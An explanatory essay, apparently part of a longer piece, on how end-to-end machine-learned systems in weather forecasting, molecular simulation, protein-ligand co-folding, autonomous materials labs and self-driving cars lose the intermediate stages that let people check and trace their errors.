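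In an invented example, a model forecasts a single temperature, given as a departure from normal, and doubles any departure by the next day. The background is 1 K. A station reads 3 K warmer than the background and has a weight of 0.5, so it adds 1.5 K. A satellite channel implies a value 2 K colder than the background and has a weight of 0.25, so it subtracts 0.5 K. The analysis is therefore 2 K.

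The next day, the departure turns out to be 5 K. The forecast from the background would have been 2 K, with a squared error of 9. The forecast from the analysis is 4 K, with a squared error of 1, so the observations lowered the squared error by 8. The bracket in the formula is 2 × (2 − 5) + 2 × (4 − 5) = −8. The station's share is 1.5 × (−8) = −12, which means it improved the forecast. The satellite channel's share is −0.5 × (−8) = +4, which means it made the forecast worse.

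### AIFS keeps the analysis

ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) replaces one stage of the pipeline, the physical forecast model, with a neural network. It still starts from an analysis and produces weather fields. It has been fully operational since 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). ECMWF trained it largely on ERA5, a reanalysis that reconstructs past weather by running one assimilation system over decades of observations. In slides from April 2026, ECMWF listed a "hard dependency" of AIFS on its conventional assimilation system. The centre therefore still computes innovations, the differences between observations and a short-range forecast, and can still detect a failing satellite.

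The gain in accuracy is large. In *A comparison of observing system experiments*, Bormann, Pinnington and colleagues at ECMWF (2026) started the centre's machine-learned model, AIFS, and its physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), from identical analyses. AIFS errors were mostly 10 to 25% smaller in the middle and upper troposphere. At five days, AIFS gained about half a day of skill over IFS in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, and a day and a half in the tropics. However, AIFS did worse in the stratosphere, and the researchers ran IFS at about 27 km instead of its operational 9 km to save computing time.

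Since the starting states were the same, the difference between the two forecasts has to come from the forecasting stage. The same reasoning applies to *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (Bonte and Vannitsem, 2026), which compares sets of 50 forecasts that AIFS and IFS made from the IFS starting states. Centres run such sets, varying the starting state slightly between forecasts, to estimate uncertainty. The two sets represented the actual error about equally well but spread out in partly different directions.

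Like the gauge that got a perfect probe, AIFS has performed worse with better input. Before ECMWF upgraded the IFS in May 2026, tests showed that AIFS forecasts became significantly worse when they started from the new version's analyses, even though these were more accurate than the old ones. AIFS had learned from analyses with different characteristics. Fine-tuning it on the new analyses fixed the problem, so this was not a self-defeating improvement in the strict sense that Wu and colleagues use. Because the analysis is a separate product, ECMWF could establish that it had improved and that the problem was how AIFS responded to it.

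The same sensitivity makes it harder to interpret experiments that withhold observations. Bormann and colleagues removed four types of observation in turn and ran both systems from the poorer analyses. AIFS usually lost more accuracy than the IFS. In five-day forecasts of tropical winds at about 12 km, it lost at least twice as much for three of the four types. The losses were modest in absolute terms. In the worst cases outside the tropics, AIFS lost about six hours of skill at day five, much less than its lead over the IFS.

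Bormann and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that AIFS adds less error of its own, so errors in the starting state may matter relatively more. The second is that removing observations changes the character of the analysis. Without stations, balloons and aircraft, average sea-level pressure fell by up to 2 hPa at high latitudes, and AIFS had not been trained on analyses like that. If the second explanation is right, part of the loss comes from the network's reaction to unfamiliar input and is a poor measure of the instruments' value. The researchers suspect that this effect may dominate where the analysis changed most, and they propose fine-tuning AIFS on each reduced set of analyses to see how much of the loss disappears.

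### Aardvark can tune its analysis to one forecast

Aardvark Weather, described in *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Allen, Markou and colleagues, 2025), replaces the whole chain with three networks. An encoder turns raw observations into a global state at time zero, a processor advances that state one day at a time, and a decoder produces forecasts for individual stations. The state at time zero is effectively an analysis, with 24 variables, such as the wind at 10 m and the temperature at several heights, on a 1.5-degree grid.

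The team trained the encoder to match ERA5, so they could score the starting state separately from the forecast and test how withholding observations affected it. Removing all the stations, ships and balloons and retraining the encoder raised the error in sea-level pressure at time zero by 85%, while removing the sounders on low-orbiting satellites raised it by 42%. For temperature at about 5.5 km, the increases were 7% and 95%, respectively. Retraining avoids the unfamiliar input that complicates the AIFS experiments, and it is practical here because the encoder trains in 13 hours.

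Aardvark produces a forecast in about a second on four graphics processors, using roughly 8% of the observations available to conventional systems. It matched or beat the American physical model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), for most variables and lead times, though it generally did not reach ECMWF's accuracy.

Up to this point, each of the three stages can be checked separately. The team then trained the encoder, the one-day processor and the decoder jointly, adjusting all three to reduce the error at weather stations for a single target, either temperature at 2 m or wind at 10 m. For each of five areas, including Europe, West Africa and the whole globe, they picked the version that did best there. Temperature errors fell by 6% in four of the areas and by 3% in the United States. Wind errors fell by 1 to 2%, except in the Pacific. For comparison, Allen and colleagues note that the latest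 IFS upgrade improved surface scores by 2 to 6% and took a large team more than a year.

The article reports no score for the state at time zero after this tuning. The encoder could have drifted, as the gauge's thermometer did, to offset a fault in the processor or the decoder. Any drift was probably small, because the tuning was short and began from a well-trained encoder, but nothing in the training target prevented it.

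Joint tuning also changes what the estimated state means. A conventional analysis gives every user the same estimate of the atmosphere. Aardvark can be tuned for two variables in five areas, so there could be up to ten versions, each with its own estimate for the same moment. If the version tuned for West African temperature has an odd wind over the Atlantic, that could be an error or a useful adjustment. The encoder still outputs temperatures and winds, so a user with the tuned weights could compare them with ERA5 or balloon measurements in an afternoon.

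### GraphDOP forecasts the observations themselves

GraphDOP, an experimental ECMWF system, removes the analysis. It takes in 12 hours of observations and predicts the observations of the next 12 hours, including raw satellite readings. Between input and output, it holds a latent state of 1,024 numbers at each of 40,320 grid nodes, about 41 million in all. A decoder can predict what an instrument would read at any place and time, so GraphDOP can still map temperature or wind, even where no instrument exists.

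ECMWF has good reasons to try forecasting directly from observations. Conventional assimilation can use an observation only if the forward model and the forecast model represent the physics behind it well enough. Centres have therefore discarded much of what satellites record through cloud or over land. GraphDOP needs no such physics and can learn from these readings. The explicit forward model lets forecasters test a temperature against a satellite reading, but it also limits how much of the data they can use.

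*AI-DOP*, an article by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues in ECMWF's winter 2025/26 newsletter, compares GraphDOP with the IFS for June 2022. For 2 m temperature in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, the IFS, at GraphDOP's resolution, starts with a root mean square error of 2.4 K against station readings, while GraphDOP starts with 1.8 K. The two converge by day four, but GraphDOP's lead in 10 m wind lasts all ten days.

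Higher in the atmosphere, the two systems perform about equally well for the first 24 to 36 hours. After that, the IFS is better outside the tropics, especially for wind at about 12 km and the pressure pattern at about 5.5 km. Boucher and colleagues found higher errors in winter, which they attribute partly to a shortage of observations of winter conditions such as snow.

The surface result partly reflects a difference between the products compared. GraphDOP learns to predict station readings directly, while the IFS figures appear to be raw model output, which centres normally post-process. In the earlier GraphDOP study, Alexe and colleagues cite a typical gain of 10 to 15% from post-processing at stations. That would reduce the IFS error from 2.4 K to between 2.0 and 2.2 K, and GraphDOP would still lead, but by less. More generally, *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent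 of physical models* (2026) reports that end-to-end systems trained on observations still trail operational physical forecasts by a significant margin.

GraphDOP also depended partly on the conventional pipeline at first. Its builders removed gross errors from some of the training data with an innovation check, discarding observations that lay too far from ERA5. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration has moved further from that pipeline with OCELOT, a research prototype of the same kind. *OCELOT* (Gholoubi, McLaren and colleagues, 2026) relies on the data providers' quality flags, limits on plausible values and simple rules, for example that the dew point may not exceed the air temperature. Such rules reject a thermometer reading of 80°C, but they would accept one that is 3 K too warm. OCELOT's error for temperature at 2 m is about 3.2 K after three hours, and it remains less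 accurate than the GFS.

### FSOI without an analysis

Laloyaux and colleagues adapted FSOI to GraphDOP by replacing the analysis and background in its formula, which GraphDOP removed. For the background x_b they use GraphDOP's 12-hour prediction of the current observations, and for the analysis x_a they use the observations that actually arrived. The difference between the two is the innovation, so the calculation doesn't need K or H.

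Building an adjoint for a physical model takes years of specialist work. A neural network's adjoint takes almost no extra work, because training the network already requires the same kind of backwards calculation, which its software does by automatic differentiation. Laloyaux and colleagues froze the network's parameters and computed how the error changes with each input observation.

They averaged the results over January and February 2023. Most types of data reduced the error of the 12-hour forecast. Channels 1 and 22 of ATMS, a microwave instrument on American satellites, were among the largest contributors. Channel 1 responds to the surface and channel 22 to humidity. Pressure readings from remote places such as the oceans had more effect than readings from Europe or the United States, where stations are dense. Conventional assimilation shows the same pattern.

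ATMS channels 4 and 17 made the forecast worse. Both respond to a mixture of surface and atmosphere. Channel 17, for instance, responds mostly to the surface in dry air and to water vapour in the tropics. Laloyaux and colleagues suggest that such mixtures are hard for GraphDOP to interpret. They leave removing the two channels and checking whether forecasts improve to future work, so the result is promising but unconfirmed.

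In northern Canada, GraphDOP forecasts run a few tenths of a degree too cold. A reading colder than the model expected makes the forecast even colder, so the reading tends to get a bad score. An accurate thermometer can therefore look harmful because the model is biased. The same problem affects FSOI in conventional systems, but there a centre can check the bias in the analysis and in the forecast separately.

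All of these results come from a reduced version of GraphDOP, which Laloyaux and colleagues trained on a selection of instruments so that the calculations would fit on a single graphics processor. They didn't aim for the best forecasts, and the full system may weigh the same channels differently. In their main result, every observation also counts equally towards the error, so the most numerous data types dominate the total.

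The team mapped the same sensitivities to see where GraphDOP gets its information. For a temperature forecast on Kerguelen, a remote island in the southern Indian Ocean, the most important satellite readings came from the west, the direction of the prevailing wind. For a storm that reached Ireland in November 2022, the important readings were near the island one day ahead and further west two and three days ahead. Weather in these latitudes travels from west to east, so a purely statistical predictor would also learn to rely on readings from the west. The abstract therefore overstates the result when it takes the maps as confirmation that GraphDOP captures real physical processes. The maps would have exposed a model that relied on readings from the wrong place, and GraphDOP passed that test. In the text, the team describe their comparison with the physics of a conventional model as "arguably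 speculations".

### A bad start or a bad forecast?

GraphDOP predicts each reading before it arrives, so innovations, the differences between observed and predicted readings, are still available without an analysis. A centre could monitor them and notice when an instrument fails abruptly. A slow drift may be harder to see, because GraphDOP predicts a satellite channel partly from that channel's own readings over the previous 12 hours. The drift could carry over into the prediction and keep the innovation small. Conventional systems have a similar problem, but their forward model relates the channel to air temperature, which balloons measure independently.

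FSOI can also still be computed, but engineers can learn less about what produced each score. If a channel makes the forecast worse in a conventional system, they can inspect the forward model H and the weights K to see which is at fault. GraphDOP's network does the work of both, with no explicit H or K to inspect.

Withholding experiments lose more of their usefulness. According to Bormann and colleagues, a very early version of ECMWF's observation-based system lost up to two orders of magnitude more skill than the IFS when they withheld observations from the finished model. That loss measures how badly the network handles missing input and reveals very little about the instrument's value. To estimate that value, ECMWF would probably have to retrain the network without the instrument, as Allen and colleagues did with Aardvark's encoder. ECMWF's researchers hope that training with deliberate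 gaps in the data will make the system more robust.

Forecasters can no longer separate errors in the starting state from errors the model makes when forecasting from it. With an analysis, a centre can compare the starting state with independent measurements, run two models from one analysis, or run one model from two analyses. ECMWF's slides cite an estimate by the meteorologist George Craig that better models could extend useful forecasts by one or two days, and better starting states by four or five. If that is right, most of the remaining improvement depends on the starting state, which GraphDOP does not expose.

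An engineer could still find the 12-hour window in which a five-day GraphDOP forecast went wrong, because beyond 12 hours the model feeds its predicted observations, which are in physical units, back in as input. But nobody can tell whether the error within that window came from GraphDOP's estimate of the weather at the start or from its prediction of how that weather would change.

### An analysis learned from observations, and tests of realism

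ECMWF has since shown that a network trained on observations can produce something like an analysis. Its *Machine learning opens new opportunities for global reanalysis* describes a prototype, AIFS-DOP, that reconstructed the atmosphere every six hours from 1981 to 2022 on a grid of about 112 km. The prototype used the preceding 30 hours of observations each time and was never trained to reproduce ERA5. The reconstruction took one working day.

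The fields have units, so ECMWF could compare them with observations that neither AIFS-DOP nor ERA5 had used. Errors in upper-level wind were close to those of ERA5 at a matching resolution, and errors in some surface variables fell between those of ERA5 and its predecessor. ECMWF also found that the air is too humid in very dry regions, small-scale motion is too weak, and hurricanes are not intense enough, which is expected on such a coarse grid. Forecasters can therefore check the reconstructed weather against independent instruments again, but they could again locate faults in a forecast only if it started from these fields. GraphDOP can output a temperature map too, but correcting that map would not change the latent state that the model carries forward.

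Forecasters can also check a model against physical laws, without a second instrument. Away from the equator, the large-scale wind is close to geostrophic balance, in which the pressure force cancels the deflection caused by the Earth's rotation. The wind then blows along lines of equal pressure at a speed of v = (g/f) × (Δz/Δx), where g is gravity, f depends on latitude, and Δz/Δx is the slope of a surface of equal pressure. At 45 degrees, f is about 0.0001 per second, so a slope of 60 m over 600 km implies a wind of nearly 10 m/s. If a model shows 20 m/s over a large area there, something is probably wrong. ECMWF found that AIFS-DOP reproduces many of the expected relationships between wind, temperature and pressure, although its builders didn't impose them.

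Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, looked for this balance inside three models that start from conventional analyses, GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather. Each model passes a latent state through 16 to 48 blocks of calculation and decodes the final state into weather. For every earlier block, the researchers trained a simple conversion, X_F = W_i X_i + b_i, that turns that block's latent state X_i into the form the decoder expects. They used the same W_i and b_i at every location, so the conversion cannot move information from one place to another.

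In all three models, the decoded forecast improved from block to block, with large weather patterns settling before small ones. The large patterns were in balance throughout, and the small ones came closer to balance with every block. The decoded fields are successive drafts of the same forecast. GraphCast's eighth block, for example, holds a draft of the six-hour forecast, not the weather three hours ahead. An auditor can therefore see at which block a feature appears, but cannot compare the drafts with the weather at intermediate times, as one could with the steps of a physical model.

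A more active test changes one variable and checks the effect on another. In a real atmosphere, temperature differences largely determine how wind changes with height, so correcting a model's temperatures should also improve its winds. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) tests this in FourCastNet, Aurora, Prithvi WxC and GraphCast by replacing their temperatures with observed ones. This shows whether a model has learned the link between the two variables, which a good average score cannot establish. The test requires a model with a temperature field that researchers can overwrite.

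A forecast can be physically consistent and still be wrong. When Alexe and colleagues used GraphDOP to forecast Hurricane Ian in September 2022, the predicted pressure, wind and waves were consistent with each other, and the eye sat in the middle of the strongest winds. But the predicted storm moved much too slowly and lingered over western Florida. Checks of physical consistency could not reveal this error, and GraphDOP has no analysis that would show whether the steering winds were wrong from the start.

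This matters most for extreme events, because a learned model may have few or no similar cases in its training data. The flood network in the first section barely responded when Li and colleagues scaled a storm beyond anything on record, and AIFS performed poorly even on analyses that differed from those it was trained on only in being better. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-impact weather, tests AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather from the same ECMWF analysis. If one of them misses a storm that the others predict, the starting state is unlikely to be the cause. The benchmark could not isolate GraphDOP's forecasting step in this way, because GraphDOP has nowhere to insert a shared analysis.

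## What do chemists lose when a model skips the energy or the docking calculation?

Chemists simulate molecules much as forecasters simulate the atmosphere. They calculate the force on every atom, move the atoms forward by a tiny time step, and repeat this thousands or millions of times. From the atoms' movement, they work out properties such as how fast molecules diffuse through a liquid.

The forces come from an intermediate quantity, the potential energy E, which depends on the positions of all the atoms. The force on an atom is the negative slope of E with respect to the atom's position, F = −dE/dx. If moving an atom 0.1 ångström (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre) to the right raises the energy by 0.02 electronvolts (eV), the force on it is 0.2 eV/Å to the left.

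The energy also gives chemists a way to check a simulation. In an isolated group of atoms, potential energy turns into kinetic energy and back, but the total stays the same. If the total rises during a simulation, something is wrong, and a chemist can see this without doing an experiment.

Density functional theory, the usual way to calculate the energy, models the electrons and is slow. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons (Fu, Wood and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*), so a system twice as large takes eight times as long. Networks trained on such calculations now come close to their accuracy in a small fraction of the time. If the network outputs an energy and software takes its slope, the network has replaced only one stage, and the energy check still works.

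Several recent networks output the forces directly. Deriving them from the slope of an energy takes two to three times as much computation, according to Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026) in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*. A direct-force network may also output an energy, but nothing ensures that its forces agree with that energy.

### Energy from nowhere

Suppose a network makes an error that pushes an atom around a point with a force F = k(−y, x), where x and y give the atom's position relative to the point and k is 0.01 eV per square ångström. If the atom moves counterclockwise on a circle of radius 1 Å, the force is always 0.01 eV/Å in the direction of travel. One trip around the circle is 2π Å long, so the atom gains about 0.063 eV by the time it returns to its starting point. That is more than twice the thermal energy at room temperature, which is about 0.026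 eV.

No energy function has this force as its slope, because the energy at the starting point would have to drop by 0.063 eV with every loop. An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss the error. *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2025) reports that even energy-based networks trained on liquid water had an average force error of about 0.019 eV/Å, almost twice the size of the faulty force. Random errors of that size largely cancel over a simulation, but the circular force adds energy on every loop.

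Bigi and colleagues measure this kind of fault by comparing pairs of slopes. If the forces come from an energy, moving atom A changes the force on atom B exactly as much as moving B changes the force on A. Their measure λ runs from 0, where every pair matches, to 1, where the forces have no such symmetry. In the example, the force along x changes by −k per ångström of y, and the force along y by +k per ångström of x, so λ is 1. Four direct-force models of water scored only 0.004 to 0.032, but the mismatch came close to 1 for atoms far apart, so the fault mostly affects movements that involve many atoms at once. An outsider can run this test on any network, though it can take three evaluations per atom.

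The researchers then simulated isolated water with two versions of one network, both trained on the same data. With energy-based forces, the temperature fluctuated around its starting value. With direct forces, it rose by about 7 degrees per picosecond of simulated time. ORB, a general-purpose direct-force model, heated the water about ten times faster, but it was at a disadvantage because its developers had not trained it on this data set.

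Chemists often add a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' speeds to hold a simulation at a set temperature. This removes the surplus heat, which is the most obvious sign of the fault. With a thermostat that rescales all the speeds together, the direct-force water was on average only 0.3 K above the target, but the oxygen atoms were 9.9 K too hot and the hydrogen atoms 4.4 K too cold. Water has two hydrogens for every oxygen, so the errors almost cancel in the average, which works out to (9.9 − 2 × 4.4)/3, or about 0.4 K. With ORB the average was 1 K too high, while the hydrogens were 36 K too hot and the oxygens 70 K too cold.

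These errors compensate for each other, but they are easy to find by checking each element's temperature separately, because all the elements should have the same temperature at equilibrium. A strong thermostat acting on each atom individually brought both elements to the target temperature but also slowed diffusion about fivefold. A chemist would therefore need much longer simulations and would lose the time saved by skipping the energy calculation.

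Bigi and colleagues still find a use for direct forces. They first train a network on direct forces, which is quick, and then fine-tune it so that the slope of its energy gives the right forces. During a simulation, the network can use direct forces for most steps and apply a correction from the energy-based forces every eighth step. The results were almost indistinguishable from those with energy-based forces throughout, and the simulation took only about 20% longer than with direct forces alone. Chemists can also monitor a total energy again.

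### Energy conservation as an entrance test

Fu and colleagues at Meta propose requiring every new model to show that it conserves energy in simulations. They ran this test on variants of their own network, eSEN, using materials and molecules unlike those in the training data. On a standard test set of inorganic materials, the direct-force variant had a slightly lower average force error than the energy-based one (0.0436 versus 0.0440 eV/Å), but in simulation only the direct-force variant's energy drifted significantly. On a second test set, of organic molecules, the direct-force variant had a clearly higher force error, so the ordinary test of force error did give some warning there.

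A model that takes its forces from an energy can still fail the test. One eSEN variant did so but considered only a limited number of each atom's nearest neighbours. When an atom moves slightly, one neighbour can replace another on the list, which makes the energy jump. The average force error rose by less than 1%, but the model stopped conserving energy. CHGNet, an established model that also takes its forces from an energy, failed the test too.

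Among the models that passed the energy check, lower test-set error was a better guide to how well a model predicted physical properties, so the check is valuable even to someone who only cares about the final result. However, it doesn't catch a model that conserves an incorrect energy. Fu and colleagues also confirmed that training on direct forces first is worthwhile, as it cut their training time by 40%.

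In a November 2026 review, Lysogorskiy and colleagues conclude that the choice between direct and energy-based forces depends on the application. Direct forces may be good enough for some searches for a stable structure, but without an energy, a search can loop without ever settling on one. Developers now have another reason to care about the energy. Matbench Discovery, a leaderboard for models of inorganic crystals, bases 40% of its combined score on thermal conductivity, which depends on how the energy curves around a stable structure. A model that fails completely on conductivity can score at most 0.6 out of 1.

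### Docking and co-folding

Drug designers want to know how a small molecule (the ligand) sits in a protein. Docking programs take the protein's structure, try many placements (poses) of the ligand, and score each one. The score rewards specific interactions, such as hydrogen bonds, and penalises clashes, where atoms overlap. Errington, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing interaction recovery of predicted protein-ligand poses*, call such programs "inherently interaction-seeking".

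A chemist can therefore find out why a pose scored best, for example because of a hydrogen bond to a particular amino acid. If the program gets a known case wrong, the chemist can look through the poses it tried to see whether the search missed the right pose or the scoring ranked it too low.

Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 remove both stages. They take the protein's amino acid sequence and a description of the ligand, start from random atom positions, and refine these step by step into a structure of the whole complex. They don't score interactions along the way, and a chemist can't break down the confidence score they output into hydrogen bonds and clashes.

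Early learned docking models, which placed a ligand in a given protein, often produced impossible molecules. *PoseBusters* (Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane, 2023) tests for plausible bond lengths, aromatic rings that are flat to within 0.25 Å, and no overlap between the ligand and the protein. On an established set of 85 complexes, the learned model DiffDock placed 72% of ligands within 2 Å of the measured position, compared with 67% for the docking program Gold. When poses also had to pass the checks, DiffDock's success rate fell to 47% and Gold's to 64%. On 308 newer complexes that none of the networks had trained on, 55% of Gold's poses were within 2 Å and also passed the checks, compared with 12% of DiffDock's.

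Those rankings are now out of date. AlphaFold 3 scores about 81% on a version of the newer set where DiffDock scored 38%, both without the validity checks. *Integrating Machine Learning into Free Energy Perturbation Workflows* reports that the physical validity of poses has also improved. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports that Boltz models can apply simple physical potentials while they generate a structure.

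The PoseBusters checks need only the finished pose, so they work equally well on docking and co-folding. But they can't establish that the right interactions hold the ligand in place. Errington and colleagues compared poses with measured structures and found many that were physically valid and close to the right position but missed key interactions. The two co-folding models they tested, both early ones, did worst.

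### Wrecking the binding site

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether co-folding models respond to the chemistry of the binding site. They changed the 11 amino acids in the protein CDK2 that hold ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. In one test they changed all 11 to glycine, which has almost no side chain to hold the ATP. In another they used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket. In a third they replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

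After the change to glycine, all four models they tested, including AlphaFold 3, still placed the ATP the same way. When rings filled the pocket, some models moved the ATP, but it stayed near the old site, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Among its confident predictions, 78% matched the measured pose when the site was intact. After the site was drastically changed, 42% to 52% still matched it, depending on the alteration.

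They ran long physical simulations of a few cases to find out whether the ligand should have stayed in the site. The probability of finding ATP there was 61% when the site was intact, 42% with glycine, and zero for the other two alterations. Leaving the ATP in place was therefore clearly wrong for those two, but defensible for glycine.

The simulations by Masters and colleagues also complicate another of their tests, in which they added methyl groups to glucose to weaken its binding. Chai-1, one of the four models, moved the sugar out of its pocket after the first methyl group was added, which they describe as the expected response. But in their simulation, that sugar was still bound 81% of the time, so Chai-1's prediction was no more physically realistic than the other models' predictions that kept ATP in place.

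Masters and colleagues trace the failure to the models' input. Most co-folding models look up related proteins in a database and align their sequences. A protein with 11 altered amino acids still has the same relatives, so the model probably receives almost the same alignment as before and predicts almost the same structure.

One referee in the published *Peer Review File* (2025) reasonably objects that developers built these models to predict how known partners fit together, so it is unsurprising that they fail to recognise a molecule that doesn't bind. Lu and Huang (2026), in *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling*, similarly point out that structure predictors often learn only from complexes that exist, so their confidence scores for a pose assume that the two molecules bind. This defends the models, but drug designers often want to know whether a molecule binds in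 the first place.

Another referee asked for experimental evidence that the alterations weaken binding, and the simulations only partly address this request. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) examines a related question, comparing predictions with measured changes in a protein's shape after a single mutation. AlphaFold 3 and the newer Boltz-2 both had limited accuracy, particularly for the mutations that disturb the protein most.

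In their reply to the referees, Masters and colleagues also report that two quick physics-based methods failed on the same cases. The first gave a stronger estimated binding energy for ATP in the pocket full of rings (−236 kJ/mol) than in the intact one (−194 kJ/mol). The second, a docking program, put the ATP about as close to its original position in the full pocket as in the intact one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to docking, because the program had to use protein structures that a co-folding model had predicted with the ligand in place. Still, a score made of named physical terms would not have exposed the error here, whereas the slow simulation did.

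### How current co-folding models perform

Co-folding now works better than docking for many practical purposes. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* compares predictions with 489 measured structures of one viral protein. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 placed 90 to 92% of the ligands in the right area, compared with 80% for the docking program DOCK3.7. Many of these ligands were unlike those in the training data, so memorization alone does not explain the models' accuracy.

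Co-folding models are less accurate on unfamiliar proteins. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* tested four models on 2,600 complexes and found that accuracy clearly depended on how similar a complex was to the training data. *MIRAGE* (2026) shows that Boltz-2 relies heavily on an alignment of related sequences when a protein family is new. It succeeded in 46% of cases with the alignment and 2% without it, compared with 66% either way for familiar families. In *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction*, the docking program HADDOCK beat all the co-folding models on complexes outside their training data, though only in a test where it did not have to predict how the protein changes shape. Newer systems are improving on unfamiliar complexes. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports that its drug design engine more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy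 on a difficult benchmark of them.

Users who can't inspect a docking score need another way to decide which predictions to trust. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) tests whether 25 poses that a model generates for the same complex agree. This takes little computation and needs no second method, but a model that has memorised a pose could produce it 25 times. Choosing the best pose from such a set is harder. *Pyrite* (2026) found that, for three public models, neither the model's own confidence nor a physics-based score ranked poses much better than chance. Physics-based scores do better at identifying which designed proteins bind their target. Lu and Huang cite an analysis of 3,766 laboratory-tested designs in which these scores helped to separate successes from failures, beyond what the structure predictors' own scores could do.

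Chemists can even recover something like an energy from a co-folding model. In physics, the more often a molecule takes a certain shape, the lower that shape's free energy. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn* (Hasyim, 2026) applies this rule to Boltz-2's output, using F = −ln p, where p is the probability that the model generates a given shape. If a protein comes out closed 999 times in 1,000 and open once, the open shape's energy is ln 999, or about 6.9 units, higher. Rare shapes would need a huge number of samples, so the method steers the sampling towards them and corrects for the steering afterwards.

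Boltz-2's landscapes contained physically reasonable changes of shape, but they favoured crystal-like structures close to the training data. Hasyim concludes that the model has learned some physics and also memorised. This result is more informative than a list of right and wrong poses. But F describes what Boltz-2 tends to generate, so a chemist still has to compare it with experiments or simulations to find out whether the molecule behaves that way.

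### Rechecking a robot's discoveries

Outside chemists could check a disputed result from a materials robot because the robot's builders had published the intermediate data. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic compounds that calculations predict to be stable. Software picks the ingredients, robots mix and heat the powders, and an instrument records how the product scatters X-rays. Other software then analyzes this diffraction pattern to check whether the target compound has formed. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

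A diffraction pattern has peaks at angles that depend on the distances between layers of atoms. Chemists test a proposed structure by calculating its pattern with a forward model and checking the residual, which is the difference between the calculated and measured patterns. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman and colleagues reviewed the A-Lab's patterns and fits and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They found that the automated fitting was unreliable and that the predictions often left out disorder, where two elements randomly share the same positions in a crystal.

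In a simplified example, an X-ray diffraction pattern can reveal disorder. Suppose the predicted compound has two metals in alternating layers 3 Å apart, so that the structure repeats every 6 Å. The angle 2θ of a peak follows from λ = 2d sin θ, where λ is the X-ray wavelength and d the repeat distance. With the common wavelength of 1.54 Å, a repeat of 6 Å gives a peak at 14.7 degrees. If the metals are mixed at random, all the layers are the same on average, so the repeat is only 3 Å and the first peak is at 29.7 degrees. A pattern without the peak at 14.7 degrees therefore suggests the disordered compound, which chemists may have known for decades. The evidence is weaker if the two metals have similar numbers of electrons, because they then scatter X-rays almost equally and the peak is faint even when the metals are ordered.

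Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do, and accepted that a human could fit the patterns better. His reply answers the complaint about the fits but doesn't settle whether the compounds were new. If the A-Lab had published only its list of successes, critics would have had to remake the compounds to raise that question.

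## Can a decision be traced when one network drives the car or controls the plasma?

A conventional self-driving system is a staged pipeline that runs many times a second. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a type and a position. Tracking follows each object over time to work out its speed and direction. Prediction estimates where the objects will go, planning chooses a path for the car, and control turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking. Anyone with a video of the street can check the intermediate outputs, such as "bicycle, 40 m ahead, staying in the left lane".

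A system that drives a car or controls a plasma outputs an action, which, unlike a forecast or a scan, changes what the sensors record next. Investigators can't rerun a real crash with one stage swapped, so they depend on what the car recorded.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents, used the car's logs to reconstruct what the software did in the last seconds before the crash. The sequence below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

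| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
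| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its way |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner produced a path around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, that path no longer worked, and the system registered an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second, because Uber wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

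The sensors detected her when the car was still about 100 m away, and the system tracked her until the crash. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, and without them it could not work out that she was crossing the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane. The prediction stage also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Even a correct classification would have helped only if it had lasted long enough for the software to measure her velocity.

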